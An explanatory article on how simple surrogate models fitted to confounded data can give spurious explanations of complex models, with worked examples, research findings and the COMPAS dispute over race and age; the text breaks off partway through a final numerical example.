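# Spurious Explanations from Simple Surrogate Models Fitted to Confounded Data

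## What surrogate models are and how their explanations can be spurious

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to a complex one, the target model, to serve as an explanation of it. The target model may be a neural network that sorts photographs or a commercial score that estimates whether a borrower will default. The surrogate may be a decision tree with three questions or a weighted sum of five features. If the tree tests income and then age, a reader will conclude that the target model bases its output on income and age.

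That conclusion can be false even when the tree reproduces almost every output of the target model. When two features are correlated in the data, a surrogate can use one to imitate a model that uses the other. The result is a spurious explanation, one that names a feature that the target model's output does not depend on.

### Why people fit a simple model to a complex one

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes that a model may be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. A surrogate offers some help in both cases because fitting one requires only queries. The analyst sends inputs to the target model, records the outputs, and trains the surrogate on the input-output pairs.

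Craven and Shavlik's mid-1990s paper, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, gave two reasons for extracting a readable model from a network, and both still hold. Designers and users need to understand how a system reaches its decisions before they can be confident in it. The network may also have learned a relationship in the data that nobody had recognised, which a readable model would reveal. Researchers still use surrogates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists LIME, a surrogate method from 2016, among the widely used tools for explanation and debugging. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026), the language model GPT-6 Astra wrote surrogates for 32 models that predict death or dependency after a stroke, using a tool that returned only the models'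 predictions.

Treating a surrogate's imitation of a black box as an explanation requires a further assumption. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) state it in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*: as long as a decision tree is a good approximation, it "mirrors the computation performed by the blackbox model". Rudin denies this, writing that a surrogate that performs almost identically to the black box "might use completely different features". Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) take an intermediate position in *Explaining Explanations in AI*. They compare surrogates to scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which experts can use to make reliable predictions within a known domain, but which mislead when presented to lay people as accounts of how the system works.

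### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs agree with the target model's on a stated set of inputs. Analysts report it as the percentage of matching classifications or, for numerical outputs, as R², the share of the variation in the target model's outputs that the surrogate explains. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares outputs with the truth. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports that some linear surrogates closely matched a neural network's outputs but predicted the data less accurately than the network did, and in some cases less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data.

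An explanation is faithful if it describes what the target model computes, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish the two. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing account of how the model reached it. If the account is unfaithful, its plausibility makes matters worse, because the judge will rely on it. They also argue that people can't check faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

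Fidelity is by far the easiest of the three to compute, and researchers often use it as a substitute for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this substitution assumes two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A fair amount of evidence now goes against that assumption. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models across 24 datasets, using SHAP, a standard attribution method, to rank the features behind each prediction. Among pairs with identical predictions, 35.4% had rankings that correlated below 0.5, and the disagreement was greatest between models of different types, such as trees and linear models. This finding is relevant to surrogates because a surrogate is usually a different type of model from its target, although the models in this study learned separately from the data and not from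 each other.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap among eleven language models on a set of yes-or-no questions. The median r² between two models' outputs was 0.718. When the researchers deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt and compared how far each model's output moved, the median fell to 0.451. The gap narrowed, and even reversed, on questions that both models answered correctly, so some of the agreement on outputs was agreement on the right answer. The surrogate in that study is an open language model standing in for a closed one. Since such a surrogate is not a simple model, the result suggests that simplicity is not the only source of the problem.

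Perfect fidelity rules out a spurious explanation if the surrogate and the target model agree on every possible combination of feature values. Changing one feature alone then changes the surrogate's output only if it also changes the target's, so the surrogate cannot depend on a feature that has no effect on the target. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes surrogates that meet this standard over the whole feature space, and others that meet it only on plausible inputs, such as those that resemble the data. Agreement on plausible inputs alone does not rule out a spurious explanation, because if two features always vary together in those inputs, a surrogate that uses one can match a target model that uses the other.

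Most surrogates fall well short of perfect fidelity because they have to be simple enough for people to read. A low-capacity model is readable because it can express only a narrow range of functions, such as weighted sums or shallow decision trees. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes a three-way trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage, the region of inputs that the surrogate has to describe. A simpler surrogate can reach the same fidelity over a smaller region. The stroke models show that a more complex surrogate can instead reach higher fidelity. GPT-6 Astra's surrogates reached a mean R² of 0.976 with a median of 128 terms, while an analyst's surrogate reached 0.959 with 42. Rudin cites an old estimate that people can handle about seven items at once.

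### Three kinds of surrogate

A global surrogate imitates the target model over its whole range of inputs. *ReasonX* (2026) gives a simple recipe, which is to train a neural network, run it on the training data, replace the true class labels with the network's predictions, and fit a decision tree of depth three to the relabeled data. Only the labels differ from ordinary training, so the tree learns to give the network's answers, including the wrong ones.

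Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, also queries the network as it grows a tree. An ordinary tree has fewer examples to work with as it grows, because each split divides them among more branches. TREPAN generates new examples for each branch by drawing each feature's value at random from that feature's own distribution, then labels them by running the network. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples before each split and stopped at 15 internal nodes. Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity between 85.7% and 95.9% on test examples from four datasets. A reader can see which features and thresholds the tree splits on, and can explain any single decision by following one path from the root to a leaf.

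A local surrogate explains one output at a time. The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. Let $f$ be the target model and $x$ the input in question. LIME first translates $x$ into components that a person can recognise, such as the words present in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then generates perturbed copies of $x$ by removing random words or greying out random patches, and runs $f$ on every copy. The explanation is the surrogate that solves

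$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $G$ is the family of permitted surrogates, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. For linear surrogates the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over the copies:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

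Here $z$ is a perturbed copy in the form that $f$ accepts, and $z'$ is the same copy as a list of ones for the components present and zeros for those absent. $D$ is a distance, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance from $x$. The penalty is infinite for any surrogate with more than $K$ non-zero weights, which limits the explanation to $K$ components. LIME picks these components with lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. The reader sees a short list of words or patches, each with a weight for or against the class.

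The meaning of those weights depends on which copies the method generates and how much each copy counts in the fit. In a toy example by Poyiadzi and colleagues, the weight on one feature changed sign as the neighbourhood around the input shrank. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) compares six local methods that all construct their neighbourhoods differently. Two of them, LIME and KernelSHAP, gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction by the same model.

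A linear probe applies a simple model to the inside of a network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced it to study what individual layers contribute. The researcher labels a set of inputs for some property, for instance whether a word is a noun, runs them through the network, and records the activations $h_\ell$ at a chosen layer $\ell$. The probe is a linear classifier on those activations,

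$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b)$$

where training sets the weights $W$ and the offset $b$, and $g$ now stands for the function that turns the result into a prediction. The researcher reads off the accuracy on fresh examples and, for a yes-or-no property, the direction in activation space along which the classifier separates the two groups.

A probe is a surrogate only in a loose sense, because it learns to reproduce a human label rather than the network's output. Barez and colleagues explain why even a highly accurate probe may not reveal what the network works with, though people are tempted to read it that way. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but later layers may never use it. The probe may also have found something that is only correlated with the property, as a word's frequency is with its part of speech. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*,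 counts this disconnect between the probe and the original model among the main limitations of the approach.

### A misled model and a misled surrogate

A collection of 1,000 photographs might contain 500 of fire engines, 490 red and ten white, and 500 of ambulances, 490 white and ten red. Colour then correlates with class, and so with any other feature that marks the class, such as a ladder on the roof. Colour and ladder are confounded features, meaning that they occur together in the data, so either can replace the other as a predictor.

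Suppose the target model responds only to the ladder and classifies every photograph correctly. A surrogate consisting of the single rule "red means fire engine" matches the target model's output on 980 of the 1,000 photographs, a fidelity of 98%. The rule is still a spurious explanation of the target model, because repainting a fire engine white changes the surrogate's output but not the target model's.

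Suppose instead that the target model responds only to colour. The same surrogate fits it perfectly, and this time the explanation is true, but the model is flawed because it will misclassify white fire engines. People often describe both cases as "picking up a spurious correlation", which hides the difference between a false explanation and a flawed model.

| | Explanation names colour | Explanation does not name colour |
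|---|---|---|
| **Model uses colour** | True explanation of a flawed model | The explanation conceals the flaw |
| **Model does not use colour** | Spurious explanation | Correct as far as colour goes |

A text classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined belongs in the top left cell. It distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, and LIME gave weight to the word "Posting". The word is unrelated to either subject, but it appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. LIME had deleted words from the message and recorded how the classifier's output changed, which is decent evidence that the classifier did respond to "Posting". The explanation worked as intended, as it did for the better-known classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture.

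Rudin describes a case that belongs in the bottom left cell. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history and make no explicit use of race. Since race correlates with both in the data, a surrogate could imitate such a model fairly well with a rule that uses only race. A black defendant would then be told that his race is the reason the model predicts he will be arrested, which is not how the model computes its prediction. She thinks something like this happened in the public dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts.

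A developer whose classifier really uses "Posting" should clean the data and retrain the model. If the explanation is spurious, a developer who does this will be trying to fix a fault the model does not have, and may never look at its actual faults.

A spurious explanation can still be true of the data. Most red vehicles in the collection are, in fact, fire engines. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, insist that an explanation's faithfulness tells us only about the model, however precise the explanation becomes. Conversely, evidence that colour predicts class in the world is not evidence that this model uses colour. Rudin prefers to call such surrogates "summaries of predictions", which is accurate but gives up on what most people wanted from them.

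GPT-6 Astra's audits of the stroke models produced 1,089 reports of problems that Liu and Yang could test against the models themselves, and 15% of these described something that was not found in the model. Most of these false reports were about subgroups and sudden steps in risk. The study does not establish how many came from confounded inputs, so the 15% figure is little help in estimating how common the bottom left cell is for features like colour. The result does show that the same audit can produce both high fidelity and false claims about the target model.

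The rule "red means fire engine" and a fidelity score of 98% are not enough to tell which row of the table applies. The surrogate uses colour whether or not the target model does, so telling the two cases apart requires other evidence.

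## How a simple surrogate comes to rely on a feature the model ignores

Ordinary fitting can produce a surrogate with a rule like "red means fire engine" even when the analyst includes every feature the target model uses. This happens when the surrogate can't compute part of the target model's output the way the target model does, and colour happens to predict that part.

### Two patches and a coloured frame

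Each image in a collection has two patches, and each patch is black or white at random. The image belongs to class 1 when the patches differ and to class 0 when they match. Each image also has a frame, which is red on 90% of the class 1 images and blue on 90% of the class 0 images. The target model compares the patches, ignores the frame and classifies every image correctly.

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ stand for the patches, with $-1$ for black and $+1$ for white, and let $c$ be $+1$ for a red frame and $-1$ for a blue one. The target model's output $f$ is $+1$ for class 1 and $-1$ for class 0, so

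$$f = -p_1 p_2$$

An analyst fits the linear surrogate

$$g = w_0 + w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + w_c c$$

by least squares, which finds the weights that minimise the average squared difference between $g$ and $f$. The sign of $g$ gives the surrogate's class.

Neither patch is any use to this surrogate. If the first patch is white, the second is still equally likely to be black or white, so the image is equally likely to belong to either class. The same is true of the second patch. Colour is useful, because $c$ equals $f$ on 90% of the images. The three inputs are uncorrelated with one another, and each has mean 0 and variance 1, so the least-squares weight on each is just its average product with $f$:

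$$w_1 = w_2 = 0, \qquad w_c = 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$$

The fitted surrogate is $g = 0.8c$. Its R² is $0.8^2 = 0.64$, and its class agrees with the target model's on 90% of the images. Anyone who reads it will conclude that the model uses the frame and ignores the patches, when the model does the opposite. Rudin objects that an explanation with 90% agreement is wrong a tenth of the time, but this one gives the wrong reason for every image, including those where it gives the same class as the model.

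Now suppose the analyst repaints each image's frame red or blue by coin toss and runs both models again without refitting the surrogate. The target model's outputs stay the same, and agreement falls to 50%. The surrogate's average squared error rises to $1 + 0.64 = 1.64$. Since the variance of $f$ is 1, R² is now $1 - 1.64 = -0.64$. A negative R² means the surrogate does worse than always guessing the average output.

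If the analyst instead goes back to the original images and adds the product $p_1p_2$ as a fourth input, least squares gives the product a weight of $-1$ and everything else a weight of 0. Colour still predicts the class as well as before, but it gets no weight because the product fully accounts for the model's output.

| Surrogate | Images | Weight on each patch | Weight on product | Weight on colour | R² | Agreement |
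|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Original | 0 | not included | 0.8 | 0.64 | 90% |
| The same, not refitted | Colour randomised | 0 | not included | 0.8 | −0.64 | 50% |
| Linear plus product | Original | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The example also complicates the common practice of using R² to measure how linear a model's behaviour is. *Faithful to What?* treats the R² of a linear surrogate as a network's "linearity score". The two-patch model would score 0.64 on the original images. If colour is randomised and the surrogate refitted, the score drops to 0 because the best linear surrogate is then a constant, even though the model has not changed.

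### What determines the colour weight

The calculation generalises to any target model that ignores colour. Call the surrogate's other inputs $x$. Let $\tilde{c}$ be colour with its linear dependence on $x$ removed, which means colour minus the best linear prediction of colour from $x$. Then split the target model's output into two parts, $f = \ell(x) + r$, where $\ell$ is the best linear approximation to $f$ from $x$ and $r$ is the remainder, the part that the surrogate cannot express without colour. The least-squares weight on colour is

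$$w_c = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f, \tilde{c})}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{c})} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, \tilde{c})}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{c})}$$

The second step works because $\tilde{c}$ is uncorrelated with every linear function of $x$, so $\ell$ contributes nothing. In the two-patch example, the patches have no linear relationship with $f$ or $c$, so $r = f$, $\tilde{c} = c$, and the weight is $0.8/1$. If the analyst adds curves or products of the inputs to the surrogate, the formula still holds as long as $x$ includes those terms.

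The weight is zero when $r$ and $\tilde{c}$ are uncorrelated. That happens if the surrogate can reproduce the target model's output from the other inputs, because then $r$ is zero. It also happens if colour is independent of all the features the target model uses.

In a less obvious case, colour does depend on those features, but the surrogate has all of them and the average colour for each value of $x$ is a linear function of $x$. Then $\tilde{c}$ averages zero at every value of $x$ and can't correlate with $r$, however badly the surrogate fits. Jointly normal inputs meet this condition. The two-patch images do not, because the average colour for a given pair of patches is $-0.8\,p_1p_2$, which depends on the product that the surrogate lacks.

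So a correlation between colour and the target model's output is not enough to give colour a weight in the surrogate. *SAILS* (2026) provides some experimental support. It uses surrogates to find which features interact with a chosen feature, and in its simulations the method correctly found no interaction for a noise feature that was strongly correlated with the chosen one. False positives became slightly more common when the data contained higher-order interactions, as one would expect from surrogates of the wrong form.

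The formula does not apply when colour is an exact linear function of the other inputs, because $\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{c})$ is then zero. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, give the extreme case of two features that always have the same value, where a surrogate that uses the wrong one has perfect fidelity. The surrogate has enough capacity to use the right feature, but both features fit the data equally well.

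A weight of 0.8 on colour does not mean that the model uses colour. Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, interpret the weight in a way that holds for any least-squares line, whether or not the truth is linear. The weight is the average, over all pairs of examples, of the difference in output divided by the difference in input, with pairs that lie further apart counting more. With several inputs, the analyst first adjusts each one linearly for the others.

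For the two-patch images, this means comparing one red-framed image with one blue-framed image. In 81% of such pairs, the red image is in class 1 and the blue one is in class 0, so the ratio is 1. In 18%, both images are in the same class and the ratio is 0. In 1%, the classes are reversed and the ratio is $-1$. The average is 0.8. Pairs with identical patches isolate the effect of the frame, and their ratio is always 0 because both images are in the same class. The weight therefore comes entirely from pairs whose patches also differ.

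*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists statements that have appeared in published applied papers, including the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. No standard attribution method supports that claim without strong further assumptions.

### When the surrogate cannot express the model's rule

The linear surrogate of the two-patch model has the right inputs but the wrong form. A much smaller difference in form can also lead a surrogate to give weight to an irrelevant feature. Berk and colleagues imagine a study in which income rises with education along the same curve for men and women, but the two groups have different levels of education. Straight lines fitted separately to the two groups have different slopes because each group covers a different part of the curve. An analyst who fits one linear model to everybody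 may therefore add an interaction term for gender and education and conclude that gender affects the return on education. If a target model predicted income from education alone, along that curve, a surrogate built this way would use gender even though the target model ignores it.

In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) suspect that a mismatch of this kind led to the claim that COMPAS depends on race. The score seems to depend non-linearly on age, but the surrogate was linear.

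Replacing straight lines with curves would fix the income example but not the two-patch one. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) studied additive surrogates, which fit a separate curve for each feature and add the results, in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*. They trained a neural network on an artificial function with known terms, including the product $x_1x_2$, and drew all the features independently from the range $-1$ to $1$. The curves for $x_1$ and $x_2$ came out as if the product were not there, because it averages to zero at any given value of $x_1$ or of $x_2$, just as a comparison between the two patches doesn't show up in either patch alone. Because the features were independent, no other feature could stand in for the product.

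Other interactions did affect the curves. The function also contained the term $|x_3|^{2|x_4|}$, whose average at a given value of $x_4$ is $1/(2|x_4|+1)$. This average appeared as a peak around zero in the curve for $x_4$. The curve therefore combined the separate effect of $x_4$ with an average over its interaction with $x_3$, and a reader could not tell the two apart.

Tan and colleagues also tested the effect of correlated features. Their bicycle rental data included both temperature and "feeling temperature", which had a correlation of 0.988. They doubled the recorded rentals for temperatures between 15 and 18, left the feeling temperature unchanged, retrained the network and fitted an additive surrogate. A bump appeared in the curves for both temperatures.

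The second bump could come from either the surrogate or the network, so this experiment does not show that a surrogate spreads one feature's effect over another. A network trained on two nearly identical columns may well use both, in which case the second bump would describe the network correctly. The two-patch example avoids this ambiguity only because it specifies what the target model computes.

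The fitting procedure must also be able to find the rule that the surrogate has the capacity to express. A decision tree of depth two can express the two-patch rule exactly by splitting on the first patch and then on the second. Rudin and Carlson explain that classical algorithms build a tree from the top down and choose each split by how well that feature predicts the outcome. Neither patch predicts the outcome alone, so such an algorithm splits on colour first. Splitting next on a patch doesn't improve agreement, which stays at 90% for the tree of depth two.

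If the tree is allowed a third level, the algorithm may happen to split each colour branch on one patch and then the other. This tree matches the target model on every image, but colour is still at the root, so a reader will take it for the most important feature. Newer algorithms that choose all the splits together would find the correct tree of depth two.

### When the feature the model uses is missing

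Suppose the surrogate receives the first patch and the colour, but not the second patch. The best prediction of $f$ is still $0.8c$, because the first patch alone carries no information about the class. This now holds for a surrogate of any capacity. A table with a separate entry for each of the four combinations of patch and colour would reach 90% agreement and no more, and so would a deep network.

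*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of surrogate, which models how features depend on one another. Leaving out an input caused substantial errors whether the true relationship was linear or an interaction.

There are ordinary reasons why a surrogate might lack an input that the model uses. The owner of a commercial score may not disclose all its inputs. LIME's surrogate for a photograph has one input for each region, so it has no input for a fine texture that a network might respond to across the whole picture. An analyst may also remove a feature on purpose.

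Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how misleading a high-fidelity surrogate could be. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States, with 37 features for each. Their target model predicted whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. They made it use race and gender but not earlier spells in jail or earlier failures to appear in court, the two features that the law students they consulted considered most relevant. The target model was itself a set of readable if-then rules, so they knew which features it used.

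They then fitted three surrogates, also sets of if-then rules. The fitting procedure could reward a surrogate for including some features and forbid it from using others. On held-out data, fidelity was 98.9% for the surrogate that used all four of these features, 97.3% for one that used none of them, and 98.2% for one that used the court and jail records but not race or gender. The last surrogate is a spurious explanation by construction, because it includes two features that the target model ignores and leaves out two that it uses. Its fidelity was still only 0.7 percentage points lower than that of the surrogate that used all four.

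Lakkaraju and Bastani attribute such results to correlated features, such as a postcode that reveals race, from which a surrogate can reconstruct the forbidden ones. That could produce these figures, but fidelity would also stay high if race and gender changed the target model's output for only a few defendants, and the three percentages do not distinguish between the two explanations.

They also prove a condition under which a surrogate of this kind must exist. Let $L$ be the rate at which the best unrestricted surrogate disagrees with the target model. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the rate at which the best complex model without the forbidden features disagrees with it, and let $\epsilon_A$ be the further fidelity lost when a readable imitation of that complex model has to avoid those features too. If a user accepts any surrogate with an error of at most $\epsilon_+$, and

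$$L + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A \le \epsilon_+,$$

then some readable surrogate without the forbidden features is accurate enough for the user to accept. The term that reflects confounding is $\epsilon_R$, which is small when the remaining features can replace the forbidden ones.

### When the surrogate may use only a few features

A surrogate can have the right form and all the right inputs and still rely on colour if the analyst limits how many features it can use. In another example, 11 random bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, replace the two patches, and the target model outputs the majority value. Colour again matches the output 90% of the time. A surrogate that gives each bit an equal vote reproduces the target model exactly, so it has the right form. But it needs all 11 bits, and each one is a weak predictor on its own.

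A single bit decides the majority only when the other ten split five against five, which happens in 252 of 1,024 cases, or 24.6%. The bit then always agrees with the output. In all other cases it agrees half the time. Its overall agreement is therefore $0.246 + 0.754/2$, or 62.3%. Several bits together do better, but the improvement is slow:

| Features in the surrogate | Agreement with the target model |
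|---|---|
| 1 bit | 62.3% |
| 3 bits | 69.1% |
| 5 bits | 75.0% |
| 7 bits | 80.9% |
| 9 bits | 87.7% |
| 11 bits | 100% |
| Colour alone | 90% |

These are the best results possible with each number of bits. Ten bits give no higher agreement than nine, because the tenth can at most turn a majority into a tie. So if the analyst allows ten features or fewer, the surrogate with the highest agreement always includes colour. If people can handle about seven items at once, a surrogate that stays within this limit and leaves out colour loses at least nine points of fidelity.

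Methods for selecting a few features have the same tendency. Lasso, which LIME uses to pick its components, penalises the sum of the absolute weights. As the penalty is lowered from a level that sets every weight to zero, the first feature to receive a weight is the one with the largest covariance with the output, assuming that all features are on the same scale. For the majority model, that covariance is 0.8 for colour and 0.246 for each bit, so lasso selects colour first.

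*Stability Selection* (2008) gives an example in which lasso selects an irrelevant feature even though the true rule is a plain sum of two others. The simulated data had 200 features and 200 examples, and the output was $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise. A third feature had no effect but had a correlation of $\rho$ with each of the first two. When $\rho$ was above 0.5, lasso always included the third feature. The threshold is 0.5 because the covariance with the output is 1 for each true feature and $2\rho$ for the third, so above 0.5 the third feature has a higher covariance with the output than either true feature. A randomised version of lasso still chose the two true features almost every time and chose the third much less often.

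When several features are strongly correlated, lasso tends to keep one or a few of them and set the coefficients of the rest to zero, as *A critical review of LASSO and its derivatives for variable selection* (2020) notes. The choice is more or less random. A reader who sees one of these features in an explanation therefore has little reason to believe that the target model uses it rather than one of the discarded features.

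Removing the limit does not always remove colour from the surrogate. A linear surrogate fitted by least squares to all 11 bits and colour still gives colour a weight of 0.47. This again results from the surrogate's form. A weighted sum rises steadily with the number of positive bits, whereas the target model's output jumps from $-1$ to $+1$, and colour helps to fit the jump. Including colour raises R² from 0.67 to 0.79 but lowers agreement from 100% to 92%, because colour now outweighs a narrow majority of the bits when the two conflict. An analyst who compared the two surrogates by R² would therefore choose the worse explanation.

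### More data, richer surrogates and smaller regions

Collecting more data here only makes the analyst more certain of the wrong answer. The standard error of the colour weight in the two-patch example is $0.6/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ images. With 100 images the estimate will usually fall between 0.68 and 0.92, and with 10,000 it will usually fall between 0.79 and 0.81. It converges on 0.8 because least squares finds the weighted sum of these inputs that comes closest to $f$ on images like these, and that sum gives colour a weight of 0.8. Berk and colleagues make the general point that the gap between a best linear approximation and the truth does not shrink as the sample grows.

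The simplicity of the surrogate is no protection either. Simple models are less prone to overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the sample that do not recur. Rudin and Carlson present a standard bound for this. If the analyst chooses from a finite set $\mathcal{F}$ of models and has $n$ training examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every model in the set satisfies

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{F}| + \log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

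With 100 candidate rules, 1,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is about 0.06. The rule "red means class 1" disagrees with the target model on about 10% of the training images, so the bound on its disagreement on new images from the same source is 16%, and the actual rate is 10%. The bound concerns patterns that appear in the sample by chance, but colour is correlated with class throughout this collection, so every new batch of images will show the same pattern.

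A richer surrogate helps if the necessary inputs are available, because it reduces $r$, but it is hard to know what to add. An analyst who knew that the two-patch surrogate needed the product of the patches would already know how the model works. Without that knowledge, the analyst can add every product of two features, but the number of products grows quickly, from three for three inputs to 666 for the 37 features in the bail data. If the target model's output depended on whether the number of white patches among five was odd or even, no set of pairs would be enough, and the surrogate would need the product of all five.

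Tan and colleagues found that adding pairs of features to an additive surrogate reduced its error in predicting rentals on the bicycle data from 0.98 to 0.60. The pairs made no difference on a set of pneumonia records, so extra capacity is not always worthwhile. The error of decision trees fell from 1.30 at depth two to 1.16 at depth four and 1.0 at depth six. But the depth-six tree had 64 leaves, and the researchers found it hard to read on a screen even at the highest resolution they could publish.

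They then gave surrogates of the bicycle network to 50 people with some training in machine learning or another technical field. Everyone who saw the tree of depth two could work out how a rise in temperature changed the prediction, and they finished the study in about 6 minutes on average. Only a quarter of those who saw the tree of depth four could do so, and they took over 17 minutes on average. The difference is large, though each group had only seven to a dozen or so people.

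The simplest surrogate, a weighted sum of two features, was the quickest to read. Everyone who saw it said that demand increases with the hour of the day, and nobody noticed the peaks at rush hour, which a straight line cannot show. Poyiadzi and colleagues observe that a reader may learn little or nothing from a deep tree or a linear model with many non-zero weights, even though both belong to model families usually called interpretable.

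The analyst can also keep the surrogate simple and fit it to a smaller region. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) notes that approximations work better over a narrow range of inputs. In the two-patch example, the analyst could fit one surrogate to the images whose first patch is black and another to the rest. When the first patch is black, $f = p_2$, and when it is white, $f = -p_2$. Both rules are linear, so both surrogates fit perfectly, and both give colour a weight of 0.

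Each surrogate is now correct within its own region, but the two show opposite effects for the second patch, so a reader who sees only one of them will get a false idea of the whole model. The analyst also has to divide the images by a feature that the model uses. If the analyst had divided them by the colour of the frame, a linear surrogate in either half would have given both patches a weight of 0.

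## The COMPAS dispute over race and age

The best-known dispute over a possibly spurious explanation concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, kept the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of defendants in Florida, and the model gave race a large weight. Critics replied that the weight came from the simple model and not from COMPAS. Neither side could settle the dispute because neither had access to the formula.

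The COMPAS software collects 137 variables, largely through a questionnaire, but its developer, equivant, objects to descriptions of the score as a function of all of them. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the risk assessment uses six inputs, and most of the other variables describe a defendant's needs. The assessment does not include race, according to the company's *Continuing the Conversation On Bias*. Other answers could still carry information about race, such as how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above minimum wage.

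### ProPublica's regression

ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County through a public records request. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, fitted to 6,172 defendants scored before trial. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the regression predicted whether a defendant scored at least 5, the threshold for "medium" risk. The features were race, sex, age bracket (under 25, 25 to 45, or over 45), number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years.

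The coefficient for black defendants, compared with white ones, was 0.477 with a standard error of 0.069, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The regression predicts a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score for a white man in the middle age bracket who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend. For a black man with the same characteristics, the predicted chance is 25.9%, which is 45% higher. ProPublica published the 45% figure. The equivalent figure for the separate violent crime score was 77%.

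ProPublica also reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. That comparison needs no surrogate, so a mistake about the formula would not change it. Such a mistake would matter for the regression if people read it as an account of what COMPAS computes. Rudin reads it that way, and thinks this may be the main flaw that the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp identified in their rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*.

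### The lowest score at each age

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to recover part of the formula from the same county's data. They started from the developer's guide for practitioners, which gives the violent score as

$$-w_1\,\text{age} - w_2\,\text{age at first arrest} + w_3\,\text{violence} + w_4\,\text{work and education} + w_5\,\text{noncompliance}$$

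The last three terms are subscales, each of which combines several answers or records. The weights are secret.

In this formula, only the two age terms can lower the score. Age at first arrest lowers it most when it equals the defendant's current age, the highest value it can take. The lowest score at any age should therefore belong to someone first arrested at that age who has the minimum on every subscale. If the data contain such a person at most ages, a plot of the lowest score at each age shows the effect of age alone, even if other inputs are missing from the data and correlated with age.

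Rudin and colleagues found that those lowest scores lie on a curve, not on the straight line the published formula implies. They approximated the curve with a spline made of straight segments joined end to end, using data from 100 people for the general score and 92 for the violent one. These are raw scores, which the software then converts to a scale from 1 to 10.

| Score | Age range | Fall in lowest raw score per year |
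|---|---|---|
| General | up to 33.27 | 0.056 |
| General | 33.27 to 49.82 | 0.033 |
| General | above 49.82 | 0.021 |
| Violent | up to 21.77 | 0.205 |
| Violent | 21.77 to 34.51 | 0.070 |
| Violent | 34.51 to 47.91 | 0.040 |
| Violent | above 47.91 | 0.026 |

The violent score falls with age almost eight times as fast among the youngest defendants as among the oldest. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) reports that the law professors Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin, in a separate study, attributed roughly 60% of the violent score to age and found that average scores drop sharply between 18 and 30.

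### How a curve in age becomes an effect of race

Suppose a score depends only on age and is 8 at age 20, 2 at age 30 and 2 at age 40. Of the 100 defendants at each age, 70, 40 and 40 respectively are black. The best straight line through the scores gives 7, 4 and 1, which is one point too low at ages 20 and 40 and two points too high at age 30.

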